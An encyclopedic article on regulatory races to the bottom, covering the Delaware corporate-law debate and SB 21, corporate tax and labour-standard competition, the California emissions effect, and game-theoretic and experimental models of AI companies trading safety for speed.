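# The race to the bottom in regulation and in AI competition

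## How a race to the bottom works, and the dispute over Delaware

A race to the bottom is a contest in which governments or firms lower a standard in response to one another until most of them are worse off than if all had kept it. The standard may be a tax rate, a factory safety rule, a limit on car exhaust, or the duties that company directors owe to shareholders. Economists and lawyers treat it as one possible outcome of regulatory competition, in which governments set rules partly to attract or keep firms, investment or people that can move. Competition can also lead to a race to the top, in which governments or firms raise a standard because those who choose among them reward them for it.

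Much of the theory comes from American company law, particularly a dispute that began in 1974 over Delaware, the small state where about half the country's publicly traded companies are incorporated. People still sometimes call a race among jurisdictions the "Delaware effect". The idea has since spread to tax, labour and environmental policy, and lately to artificial intelligence. People now apply it to companies that cut safety work to keep up with rivals and to governments that weaken AI rules to keep developers from leaving.

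### Two states and twenty firms

In a simple example, two states each host 10 firms, and each firm is worth 1 to its host state. Both states begin with a strict rule. A state that relaxes the rule suffers harm of 4, such as sicker workers or dirtier rivers, after subtracting whatever the lax rule saves. If only one state relaxes the rule, 5 firms move there from the other state. If both relax it, no firm has a reason to move.

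If both states stay strict, each has 10 firms, counting 1 point each, and scores 10. If only one goes lax, it has 15 firms but loses 4 points to the harm from lax rules, so it scores 11 and its neighbour drops to 5. If both go lax, each has its original 10 firms but loses 4 points to harm, so it scores 6.

| What a state ends up with | Neighbour is strict | Neighbour is lax |
|---|---|---|
| It stays strict | 10 | 5 |
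| It goes lax | 11 | 6 |

In either column, the lax rule gives a state 1 more than the strict rule. Each state therefore relaxes its rule no matter what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 6 when they could have had 10, even though neither has miscalculated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Foreseeing the outcome does not help a state escape it, because a state that keeps the strict rule alone gets 5 instead of 6.

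The margin of 1 is the 5 firms at stake minus the 4 of harm, so a larger harm can stop the race. Suppose the harm is 6 and falls entirely on the state that relaxes its rules. If its neighbour is strict, a state gets 9 by going lax and 10 by staying strict. If its neighbour is lax, it gets 4 by going lax and 5 by staying strict. Neither state relaxes its rules, although the firms are just as ready to move as before.

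The outcome changes if the harm stays at 6 but 3 of it falls on the other state, as when smoke drifts over a border. Harm from a lax rule that falls on people outside the jurisdiction or firm that chose it is called a spillover. A state that relaxes its rule alone now has 15 firms less the 3 of harm it bears, which leaves 12. Its strict neighbour has 5 firms less 3 of harm, which leaves 2. If the neighbour relaxes too, it has 10 firms less 3 of its own harm and 3 from the other state, which leaves 4. Both states therefore relax and end at 4, even though the rule is exactly as harmful as it was when each state bore all the harm from its own rule and neither would relax.

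Three conditions for a race follow from the arithmetic. First, firms must be able to move. If only 3 of them would cross the border in the first case, going lax alone would yield 9 and nobody would start. Second, lawmakers must want the firms, because a state that earns nothing from a firm has no reason to bid for it. Third, the harm that lawmakers count must be smaller than the value of the firms at stake. In the first case the harm was 4 and the firms were worth 5, even though all the harm fell at home and counted in full. A harm larger than the firms' value can still meet this condition if lawmakers undercount it because the people who suffer it live elsewhere or have little influence at home. If the whole harm of 6 falls on residents whom lawmakers count at half weight, the lawmakers count a harm of 3, relax the rules, and leave their state with 4.

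A floor that binds both states would keep each at 10, but this helps only if the strict rule was worth having. If the rule cost firms more than its protection was worth, competition would remove a bad rule and a floor would preserve it. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) places company law within a wider argument about federal government, which is that states competing for residents and firms can match their policies to what people want and try out new ones, but will also do too much of anything whose costs fall outside their borders.

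### Cary's charge against Delaware

Incorporation is the legal founding of a company in a state, whose law then governs relations between the company's managers and shareholders. An American company may incorporate in any state, regardless of where its offices and factories are, and can change states later if its board proposes the move and its shareholders approve. It pays a franchise tax to the state where it is incorporated. Few things a government regulates can move so easily, which is one reason scholars in other fields use company law as their model case.

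New Jersey was the first state to benefit greatly. Its 1896 statute gave those who ran companies more freedom than other states allowed, and large firms went there. When New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, the business went to Delaware, which kept its own similar statute. Delaware has led the market ever since (Bebchuk and Hamdani, *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk*, 2002). In a 1933 dissent in a case about a Florida tax on chain stores, Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the race had been "one not of diligence but of laxity".

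The modern debate starts with William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share markets. Cary's article of 1974, *Federalism and Corporate Law*, begins from who makes the choice. Managers decide where a company incorporates and whether it later moves, so a state that wants the business must please managers. Delaware wanted it badly. By Cary's figures, which Loewenstein (2000) reviews in *Delaware as Demon*, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in January 1973 were Delaware corporations, and corporate fees brought in roughly a quarter of the state's revenue. (Romano puts the average at 17 per cent of tax revenue for 1966 to 2000, and at 20 per cent or more from 1992.)

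Cary argued that Delaware's legislature and courts therefore worked together to produce law that favoured managers at shareholders' expense. If another state offered managers something better, Delaware would match it, and other states would copy Delaware to keep their own companies. Cary called this a race for the bottom. He proposed federal minimum standards so that no state could attract companies by offering shareholders less protection, but he did not ask Congress to take over all of company law.

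Cary's evidence was weaker than his theory. One of his few statutory examples was that Delaware let companies cover their directors' legal costs and liabilities more broadly than New York did. As Loewenstein observes, Cary did not explain why this would hurt shareholders, who may well want capable people to be willing to serve. Most of the article discusses Delaware court decisions that Cary thought were too favorable to managers. Using them to show that standards had fallen requires an independent idea of what the best law would be.

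### Winter's reply and Bebchuk's rejoinder

Ralph Winter, then a law professor and later a federal judge, replied to Cary in 1977. Winter accepted that states compete and that managers choose among them, but argued that Cary had left out investors. Investors influence that choice before they own any shares, because they decide how much to pay for them.

According to this argument, competition between states for incorporations is a race to the top. If a state's law lets managers enrich themselves, investors will expect that and offer less for shares in companies that incorporate there. Those companies will raise less money for each share they sell, so their capital will cost more than their competitors' does, which will reduce their margins, earnings and share price. A low share price attracts a hostile bidder, who can buy control, dismiss the managers, reincorporate the company under better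 law and profit from the rise in value. Managers who want to keep their jobs will therefore choose the law that investors prefer, and states that want incorporations will have to supply it.

Cary and Winter disagree about whether shareholders have a say in the company law that could harm them. Most shareholders of Delaware companies live outside Delaware and cannot vote there, but Romano denies that this apparent spillover is significant. She argues that company law governs a bargain between managers and shareholders, that its costs and benefits fall on those two groups, and that both can take the law into account when they deal with each other. Shareholders can respond to bad law by paying less for shares, but residents of a town downstream of a factory have no such recourse. So even if Winter was right about Delaware, competition could still be harmful where the victims have no dealings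 with the firm.

The last link in the chain depends on hostile takeovers, which state company law also governs. If a state makes takeovers difficult, managers need to worry much less about a low share price. Romano, who on the whole sides with Winter, concedes that a takeover undercuts the usual alignment of interests between managers and shareholders because it ends their relationship.

Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School has pressed this rejoinder since the early 1990s. It holds even if investors correctly judge how a law affects a company's value. Suppose that a chief executive owns 1 per cent of a company worth $1 billion, and that a law which makes the board hard to remove would reduce that value by 2 per cent. Shareholders together would lose $20 million, but the executive's share of the loss would be $200,000. If the law is likely to add several years to a job that pays millions,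 the executive will prefer it. If the law instead halved the company's value, the executive would lose $5 million and might well oppose it. Managers can thus favour rules that entrench them as long as the loss in value is moderate. Market pressure of the kind Winter described limits that loss but does not eliminate it.

Competition may therefore work well on some rules and badly on others. In *The Market for Corporate Law*, Bar-Gill, Barzuza and Bebchuk build a model in which competing states adopt the best rules on matters that have little effect on managers' private benefits, but not on matters that have a large effect. Takeover defence is the obvious example of the second kind. There is no reason to expect a race to the bottom on procedural questions, where managers and shareholders want the same thing.

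### Which law do firms choose?

Nearly fifty years after Cary, Marcel Kahan of New York University argued in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* (2023) that scholars had been treating three questions as one: which state's law a company chooses, whether states compete for incorporations, and whether federal law would be better. The answers are largely independent. For example, companies can have a real choice of law even if no state is trying to attract them, as long as the states' laws differ.

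Kahan thinks the two camps are closer on what firms choose than their slogans suggest, and differ only in degree. If the race had reached the true bottom, managers would have taken everything and American shares would be worthless, which they are not. Reaching the true top would require managers to have either no power over the decision or the same interests as shareholders. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two of the best-known defenders of state competition, agree with Bebchuk that managers regularly adopt takeover defences that lower the firm's value.

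Before a company first sells shares to the public, its owners have reason to choose good law, because they bear any discount that investors apply for bad law. *Competing Views on the Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (Bebchuk, 2022) restates Bebchuk's answer that companies last for decades after that sale, while circumstances and the law change. Once a company is public, moving to another state requires the approval of both the board and the shareholders. Managers therefore need to win a shareholder vote to move to a worse law, but they can avoid a better one by persuading the board not to propose the move.

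Kahan doubts that shareholders now approve many harmful moves, because pension funds and mutual funds hold large stakes, vote on the same questions at many companies and can buy advice. An executive close to retirement also gains little from a law that protects the job and may gain more from a higher share price. These points weaken Cary's picture of managers who move companies at will, but they do less to weaken the argument about the quiet veto, although Kahan notes that outside directors have more power on boards than they used to. Share-price studies have not settled the matter. *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2002) finds their results entirely consistent with competition that works poorly on takeovers.

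### Do states compete at all?

Cary and Winter both assumed that states compete. In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, Kahan and Kamar (2002) looked at what states stood to gain and concluded that only Delaware was making a serious effort to compete.

Their case is mostly about money. Forty-five states charged companies a low flat tax, a tax on business done in the state (which a company owes wherever it incorporates), or both. To compare the rest, Kahan and Kamar calculated the annual tax on a hypothetical company with $600 million in assets. Apart from Delaware, only Georgia would have earned more than $1,000 a year from such a company if the company did no business in the state. Even with 2,000 public companies incorporated there, Georgia would have collected less than $9 million a year. Nevada, reputed to be Delaware's main rival, had about 250 public companies and earned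 about $26,200 a year from their decision to incorporate there. Delaware took in about $600 million in 2001, or $3,000 for every household of four by Bebchuk and Hamdani's calculation.

Extra work for local lawyers might have been another motive, but Kahan and Kamar estimated that it was worth only a modest sum to other states. States also didn't behave like rivals. Companies prize Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialised court whose expert judges decide company disputes quickly, yet no other state had made a meaningful effort to replicate it. Loewenstein, who sat on the bar committee that recommended a new company statute to Colorado's legislature in 1993, recalls that lawyers wanted a modern code for convenience and professional pride. He recalls no sign that Colorado businesses were leaving because of the old one.

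Bebchuk and Hamdani accept these facts but explain them differently. By their count, about 85 per cent of companies that incorporated outside their home state chose Delaware. They argue that small states would love to have Delaware's income from incorporations but don't compete for it because they would lose. Delaware offers a large stock of precedents and a legal system that lawyers and investors everywhere already know, and this advantage grows as more companies incorporate there. A rival could not attract many companies by charging less, since Delaware's tax never exceeded $150,000 for any one firm. If a rival wrote better rules, Delaware could copy them before many companies had moved. The new rules would also have to suit managers as well as shareholders, since a board must propose any move.

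Kahan and Kamar put more weight on politics. States are not businesses, most have probably never seriously considered competing with Delaware, and creating a new court would mean fighting trial lawyers and perhaps amending a constitution. If politics keeps states out, a competitor can appear whenever some state's politics change. Kahan adds that small jurisdictions are the most likely to try, presumably because the same revenue matters more to them.

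Romano rejects the premise, arguing that states can compete by keeping the companies they have, without trying to unseat Delaware. The best evidence for this comes from the 1980s. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held that outside directors had breached their duty by approving a merger without properly informing themselves about the company's value. Liability insurance for directors was already hard to get. By 1987 thirty-five states had changed their law to reduce directors' exposure to liability. In a number of them, the stated aim in the legislative record was to stop local firms from reincorporating in Delaware, which had changed its own law early.

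This is good evidence that legislators feared losing companies, and the two-state example shows why that fear is enough to make a state relax its rules. A strict state with a lax neighbour falls from 10 to 5 whether or not it wanted the neighbour's firms. But the episode doesn't show whether the race was to the bottom or the top. Thirty-five states lowered a standard of liability within about two years, partly because others had, as Cary would have predicted. Romano sees the change as a service to shareholders, who also needed good directors to stay. She could also point out that most states copied Delaware's moderate version, which lets a company amend its charter to limit directors' liability for carelessness.

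Romano also argues that the mere possibility of a new rival keeps Delaware alert. That requires rivals to be able to enter easily, but both 2002 studies describe barriers that make entry hard.

Nevada has since complicated the dispute. In 2003 it raised its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100, and during the 2000s it gave managers much stronger protection from shareholder lawsuits than Delaware does. According to Kahan's review, Nevada attracts 6 to 7 per cent of incorporations by firms that leave their home state, and more recently several well-known companies have left Delaware for Nevada or Texas. Michal Barzuza, who documented Nevada's strategy, interprets it as an attempt to attract firms that want lax law. Larry Ribstein suggested instead that small companies may save more by avoiding frivolous suits than their shareholders lose from weaker protection. Romano considers Nevada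 clear proof that states compete for incorporations, while Kahan treats it as a niche competitor and a sign that other states could have entered the market all along.

A state can also pass bad law without competing with other states. More than forty states have passed statutes that hinder hostile takeovers. Romano finds that the usual sponsor was a local company that faced a bid or expected one, and that Delaware, normally among the first to adopt a new company law, adopted these statutes late and in milder form. If competition alone explained them, Delaware would have led, because it competes hardest. The pattern looks more like lobbying by local managers who feared takeovers, and Kahan and Kamar accordingly expect states that do not compete to favour managers more than they would if they did.

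### Would federal law be better?

Cary's remedy assumed that Congress would protect shareholders better than the states did, but Congress is lobbied too. Bebchuk's side replies that managers who lobby a competing state are seeking additions to a law that already favours them, while in Congress the law would start out neutral. Kahan is not persuaded, because Delaware has a reason to resist demands that would drive companies away and Congress does not. Romano worries about the opposite problem, that Congress overreacts to scandals, and found no good evidence that the governance rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the Enron accounting fraud, made companies more valuable. Kahan replies that many of the same studies do not show a loss in value either.

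The federal government influences competition among states just by being able to step in. Bebchuk and Hamdani consider federal intervention a greater threat to Delaware than competition from any other state. Mark Roe goes further and argues that Delaware either supplies the law federal lawmakers want or loses that area of law to them. To the extent that this is right, Delaware law is partly a product of federal pressure and is a poor guide to what state competition would produce without it.

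Bebchuk has also proposed a milder reform than Cary's minimum standards, in which Congress would offer federal incorporation as an option and let shareholders move a company without the board's consent. This would remove the managers' veto but still let companies choose which law governs them. Kahan finds weak reasons to expect a mandatory federal law to improve on the law of states that do not compete for incorporations, and no clear answer on whether it would improve on Delaware's. If the mandatory law turned out badly, companies could not avoid it by moving to another state.

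## Where standards fell, held or rose

Share prices are one way to test whether competition among states helps or hurts shareholders. Event studies compare how a share moved around an announcement with how it would be expected to move given the rest of the market. Older event studies found that share prices rose by about 1 per cent on average when American companies announced that they would change their state of incorporation, most often to Delaware.

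Winter's supporters cite this rise in share prices, but it has other possible explanations. Companies often reincorporate ahead of a bigger step, such as a series of acquisitions, and investors may be welcoming that step. The sample also omits companies whose boards stay put to avoid a better law, because they have no move to announce. Even without these problems, the result would show only that one state's law is better than another's, and competition could have made both worse.

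Recent moves, nearly all of them to Texas or Nevada, show no such rise. *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026), from the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative, reports an average reaction of −0.22 per cent to 47 announcements, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample is too small to detect an effect much below 1.1 per cent, and the compilers had not yet verified the announcement dates of 30 firms.

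### Delaware's 2025 law

A change in one state's law makes a better test, because it affects every company incorporated there at once, whatever their plans. Delaware supplied one in 2025. The trouble began in January 2024, when its Court of Chancery cancelled a $56 billion pay package that Tesla had granted its chief executive, Elon Musk. As Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues recount in *Is “DExit” real?*, the court held that Musk had controlled the negotiation with only 21.9 per cent of the shares. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas, and Musk urged other companies to avoid Delaware. (Delaware's Supreme Court let Musk keep the pay in December 2025.)

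Other controlling shareholders then announced plans to leave Delaware, which gets roughly 30 per cent of its operating budget from franchise tax. In March 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) within weeks of first seeing it. WGMD carried the announcement of its signing as *Governor Meyer Signs Senate Bill 21 Strengthening Delaware’s Corporate Law*, which cited "growing indications" that companies were moving or considering it.

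SB 21 concerns deals in which a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest, for example by selling another business to the company. Delaware judges used to examine whether the price and terms of such a deal were fair unless both independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders had approved it. Now either approval is enough, except when the controller is buying out the other shareholders. Under the law, nobody with less than a third of the votes counts as a controller, so Musk would not have counted as one. The law also narrows shareholders' right to inspect company records.

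*The New Political Economy of Delaware Corporate Lawmaking* (Kahan and Rock, 2026) traces the change partly to the rise of controlled companies with two classes of shares, one of which carries extra votes. These companies can credibly threaten to leave Delaware. A shareholder vote is a weak check when the person who wants to move holds most of the votes, though Kahan had earlier doubted that shareholders would approve many harmful moves. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, left for Texas in December 2025 after its controlling shareholder approved the move by written consent, without a meeting.

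In *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, Khoo and Tallarita (2025) measured investors' reaction to SB 21 by comparing the 1,000 largest companies incorporated in Delaware with the 1,000 largest incorporated elsewhere in the United States. Around the bill's announcement, the Delaware companies' shares fell by about 1.4 per cent relative to the others, a loss they estimated at roughly $700 billion. The fall was about 1.6 percentage points larger at companies where a block of shareholders held more than 15 per cent of the votes, and about 2.4 points larger at companies with two classes of shares. Actively managed funds also cut their holdings of Delaware companies relative to funds that track an index.

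Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates, found no such effect in *Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), which covers companies in the S&P 500 index from the bill's introduction to its signing. Delaware companies did no worse than others, and those with two classes of shares did no worse than the rest. But a difference of 1.4 per cent is hard to detect over more than five weeks of ordinary price movements, and the S&P 500 leaves out most of the smaller companies in the other sample. Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff also call their analysis simple and note that it lacks the usual controls for size and industry. Khoo and Tallarita's study has the stronger design, and they found larger losses where insiders have more power, as one would expect if investors feared self-dealing.

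If they are right, investors do mark shares down when the law gets worse for them, as Winter argued. But the rest of his argument did not hold in this case. Lower prices did not stop Delaware from enacting the bill, and a hostile bidder cannot take control from someone who holds a majority of the votes. Delaware relaxed a protection for investors because companies threatened to leave, as Cary would have predicted, although the pressure came more from controlling shareholders than from hired managers.

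One defence of the law is that Delaware's courts had become too strict. Pacces (2026) argues in *What Europe can learn from the law & economics of Delaware SB 21* that judges had extended a safeguard designed for buyouts to nearly every deal in which a controlling shareholder had a conflict of interest, which risked blocking deals that would have benefited everyone. Some of the fall in share prices reversed after amendments clarified the courts' role, so part of the fall may have reflected uncertainty about how judges would apply the law. Khoo and Tallarita reply that investors hardly reacted in 2024 when Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed the strict rule. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the court said its ruling did not change the law and investors may have expected it.

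Pacces also points out that founders kept choosing Delaware. Verstein's *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* (2026) found that about 30 per cent more corporations formed there in 2025 than in 2024, while formations in the rest of the country stayed flat. But the increase began before legislators announced SB 21, and Verstein does not claim to know what caused the increase. Most of these companies are private, and their founders may one day be controlling shareholders.

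Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21 in February 2026 and ruled that it applies retroactively, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL Amendments Adopted as SB 21* (2026). Judges can still decide whether an approval met the law's conditions, such as whether the shareholders who voted were properly informed.

Delaware's concession, SB 21, did not stop companies from leaving. By July 2026, Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) had counted 33 companies worth more than $250 million that left Delaware and 5 that moved in. The 33 are a small share of Delaware's companies. Foley, a law firm whose partners helped write Texas's new company law, finds in *DExit One Year Later* that most companies proposing to leave are founder-led or have a controlling shareholder. SB 21 did not change Delaware's franchise tax. *The State of US Reincorporations*,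 by Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt, finds that half of the already public companies that proposed a change of state in the second half of 2025 cited that tax.

The trend in Delaware's share of new stock-market listings is less clear. Foley puts the share at about 62 per cent in 2025, after roughly a decade between 80 and 93 per cent. For companies worth more than $250 million, Analysis Group reports that it fell only to 77 per cent in 2025 and recovered to 87 per cent in the first half of 2026. Jenkins (2026), in *IPOs*, reports 67 per cent for the same half-year in a wider sample that excludes shell companies formed to buy other businesses. Delaware's share seems to have fallen among smaller listings and recovered among larger ones.

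Delaware's rivals are trying harder than they were in 2002, when Kahan and Kamar found that no other state had seriously tried to copy its Court of Chancery. Texas opened a specialised business court in September 2024. In 2025 it let companies bar shareholders with less than 3 per cent of the shares from suing on the company's behalf, a threshold of $3 billion at a company worth $100 billion. Nevada widened its protection of directors the same year.

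A threat to leave can also be empty. When Delaware banned bylaws that made shareholders who lost a lawsuit pay the company's legal costs, critics predicted that companies would leave. Frankenreiter's *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, shows that the exodus never came. Companies even stopped adopting such bylaws in states that had not banned them.

### Company tax

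Tax rates are easier to compare across countries than company law. Across the countries and territories tracked by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the average statutory tax rate on company profits fell from 28.0 per cent in 2000 to 21.7 per cent in 2019. The decline then slowed from about a third of a percentage point a year to less than a tenth, and the average stood at 21.2 per cent in 2025.

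A falling average does not show that countries were responding to one another, since they might each have decided that lower rates were good policy. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano used data on 21 rich countries from the 1980s and 1990s. They found that governments cut their rates when others did, and that the removal of controls on moving capital abroad accounted for most of the decline. This is about as close as the evidence comes to the race in the two-state example, which happens only if firms can move.

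Revenue from company tax has risen as a share of GDP in the latest data, even though tax rates have fallen. Governments often reduced deductions when they cut rates, and profits can grow faster than the rest of the economy. The data don't show how much governments would have collected if rates had held, so a country could still be losing from tax competition while its receipts grow.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a low-tax country charges such a group 5 per cent on its profits there, another country, usually the one where the parent company is based, may collect the remaining 10 percentage points. The group pays 15 per cent either way, so the low rate no longer attracts it, and the low-tax country loses revenue it could have collected itself. Bermuda, which had no tax on company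 profits, introduced one of 15 per cent for large multinationals in 2025.

Statutory rates had levelled off before the first countries applied the minimum tax in 2024, so the tax cannot have done much to slow their fall. Some governments may have held back from cutting rates in anticipation, but the average was already far above the 15 per cent minimum. The tax matters more for countries that charged very little. Even there, it exempts some profit based on a group's payroll and physical assets, so governments can still compete for factories and offices. It also does not cover some subsidies and tax credits.

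The United States has since weakened the arrangement. President Trump rejected the deal in January 2025, and a year later the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned elsewhere. A country can still charge its own 15 per cent minimum on what an American group earns within its borders. If it doesn't, the main remaining safeguard is America's own tax on foreign profits. That tax lets a group average the taxes it pays in high-tax and low-tax countries, so a low-tax country may again gain by undercutting others to attract American business.

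### Labour standards

Two large studies of labour standards appear to contradict each other. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) followed 135 countries over 17 years, using an index of workers' rights to organise and bargain collectively. It found that a country's standards tend to fall when standards elsewhere fall, and that the link was stronger for enforcement than for written law. That makes sense if governments are competing for investment, because sending out fewer inspectors draws less public opposition than repealing a law.

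In *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2022), Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked for evidence that countries cut labor standards in response to cuts by their trade rivals, and did not find it. They separated cuts from improvements because a statistical model that estimates a single link between a country's standards and everyone else's will show a positive link whether countries copy each other's cuts or each other's improvements. They also focused on countries that compete for the same export markets, where the pressure to undercut should be strong, because movement among countries in general may reflect shared politics or a common economic shock.

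Their design is the better test of a race driven by trade. It tests competition for foreign investment less well, since a country may lose a factory to a place whose exports are quite different from its own. Davies and Vadlamannati found that countries' standards depend on one another, but that is also compatible with a race to the top.

Neither study can easily detect regulatory chill, in which lawmakers don't lower standards but don't raise them either, because they fear losing business. If the two states in the first example both already have the lax rule, each scores 6. A state that tightened its rule alone would drop to 5, so neither does, although each would score 10 if both tightened. Researchers who began collecting data then would find no cuts and might conclude there was no race, even though the states were stuck in the outcome a race produces.

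To identify regulatory chill, researchers have to estimate what standards would have been without the fear of losing business. Rising incomes usually bring demands for better protection, so standards that stay flat while a country grows richer suggest chill, but they could also reflect weak unions or voters with other priorities. Lawmakers' own explanations help somewhat, though a politician who dislikes a proposal for other reasons may blame foreign competition instead.

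### Car emissions and the California effect

Car exhaust standards have become stricter. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, attributed this to what he named the California effect, in which strict rules in a large market spread to other places because firms must meet them to sell in that market. California had smog and many drivers, and federal law let it set stricter exhaust limits for new cars than the rest of the country.

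The limits applied to every new car sold in California, wherever it was built, so a carmaker could not avoid them by moving a factory. Few could afford to give up so many customers. Those that stayed had to decide whether to build the cars they sold elsewhere to the same limits. Suppose a firm sells 100,000 cars a year, 40,000 of them in the strict market, and cleaner equipment costs $200 a car. Leaving the equipment off the other 60,000 cars would save $12 million a year. If designing, testing and building a second version costs $15 million a year, the firm will fit the equipment to every car. If the strict market took only 10,000 of its cars, a second version would save $18 million and the firm would build both. The size of the strict market and the cost of making two versions therefore determine how much the rule changes cars sold elsewhere when no other government acts.

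The last step is political, because a firm that already makes the cleaner car loses little if other governments require it, and gains an advantage over competitors that don't make it. Vogel's main European example is Germany in the 1980s. German carmakers sold many cars in the United States and already knew how to meet American limits. Germany pressed for stricter limits across the European Community, but countries such as France and Italy, whose carmakers depended more on small cars sold at home, resisted.

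Later studies tested this across many countries. Perkins and Neumayer, in *Does the "California Effect" Operate Across Borders?* (2012), found that countries exporting cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. Saikawa, in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (2013), found that competition in export markets pushed countries to adopt tighter standards. Richer countries might have cleaned up their cars anyway, so these links to export markets support Vogel's account better than a rise in standards alone would. The studies don't show that the standards reached the best level, or that officials enforced them once cars were on the road.

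In *Is There a "California Effect" in US Environmental Policymaking?* (2002), Fredriksson and Millimet tested for a broader effect, whether other states followed California in how much their industries spent on controlling pollution. They found only weak evidence of this. The finding counts less against Vogel's argument than the title suggests, because most of that spending goes on factory smoke and waste, and a factory in Ohio can sell to Californians without meeting California's smokestack rules.

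### Where a firm is and what it sells

Company law, taxes on profits and most labour law apply to a firm because of where it is incorporated, where it books its profits or where its workers are. A firm can escape these rules by moving. A limit on car exhaust applies to all cars sold in a market, wherever they are made, so a carmaker can escape it only by giving up its customers there. That removes the first condition for a race. A government may still lose a factory's jobs if production costs are lower elsewhere, but relaxing the exhaust limit would not bring them back.

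Governments can sometimes turn a rule about how goods are made into a rule about what can be sold. The European Union has passed a ban on selling goods made with forced labour, due to apply from December 2027, so a producer cannot escape it by moving to a country that tolerates the practice. Such a ban is harder to check than a limit on car exhaust, because inspectors cannot tell from a shirt how its maker treated the people who sewed it. Rules on sale also work only if firms are unwilling to lose the market. If a small country sets an unusual standard, firms may stop selling some products there.

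A large market does not protect a rule from a higher level of government, which can overturn it without any company having to leave that market. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions that revoked federal permission for three of California's vehicle rules, including one that would have ended sales of most new petrol cars by 2035. California sued in response.

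## Competition among AI companies and their safety practices

AI companies can race to the bottom without anyone moving to another jurisdiction, because each company sets its own safety standards. These include how long it tests a model before release, how well it guards the model against theft and how much computing power it devotes to safety research. A company is tempted to lower its standards because offering a more capable system before its rivals may win it their customers, along with scarce chips and researchers. The system can also harm people who have never used it.

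Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that being first is not always worth much. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and may face clearer rules. If those advantages are large enough, it makes little sense to cut safety work to save time. The race may also have no end point, in which case companies compete to stay ahead and feel the most pressure when the gap between them is small.

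Drug makers also gain from being first to market, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators will not let them sell a drug without trials, injured patients can sue, and doctors avoid drugs with a bad record. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that regulation, liability and buyers' preferences are weaker safeguards in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. A company also has little financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders if no rule forbids it and the victims cannot sue.

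### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

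Suppose all the teams know one another's skill, and the best team leads the second-best by 0.2. The second team can overtake by choosing a safety level just over 0.2 below the leader's. With enmity 1, it will do so whenever it can, because it prefers even a small chance of winning safely to letting the leader win. The leader can stop it only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With enmity 0.5, the second team would rather let a fairly careful leader win than take over at much greater risk, so the leader can keep its safety at 0.4.

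Adding teams usually increases the danger, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

In that model, only the winner gets anything. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead let developers earn money during the race and asked how its length matters. In their main example, a developer who ignores safety works 1.5 times as fast but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers in their model tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

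In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything else. If all developers cut corners, they reach it 1.5 times as fast and do better than if all were careful, unless the risk of a setback exceeds 33 per cent. But a developer who cuts corners against a careful rival takes the whole prize instead of half, so careful behaviour spreads only if the risk exceeds 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers race to the bottom, cutting corners even though they would all do better if all were careful. Below 33 per cent, compulsory safety would leave developers worse off, although harm to the public could still justify it.

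In a long race, income along the way matters more than the prize for winning. Careful developers then tend to prevail if the risk of a setback or of getting caught is high enough. A company that believes the decisive breakthrough is close could therefore become less careful, even if the danger has not changed.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game online. The 340 who finished played in pairs, each acting as a company. They received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more. Winning the race was worth £2.

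In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid about 3 pence more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. A winner who had made unsafe choices risked losing everything earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

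From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 58 per cent of the time. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but the rate was about 56 per cent in both groups. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, where the rate was 64 per cent. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict unsafe choices.

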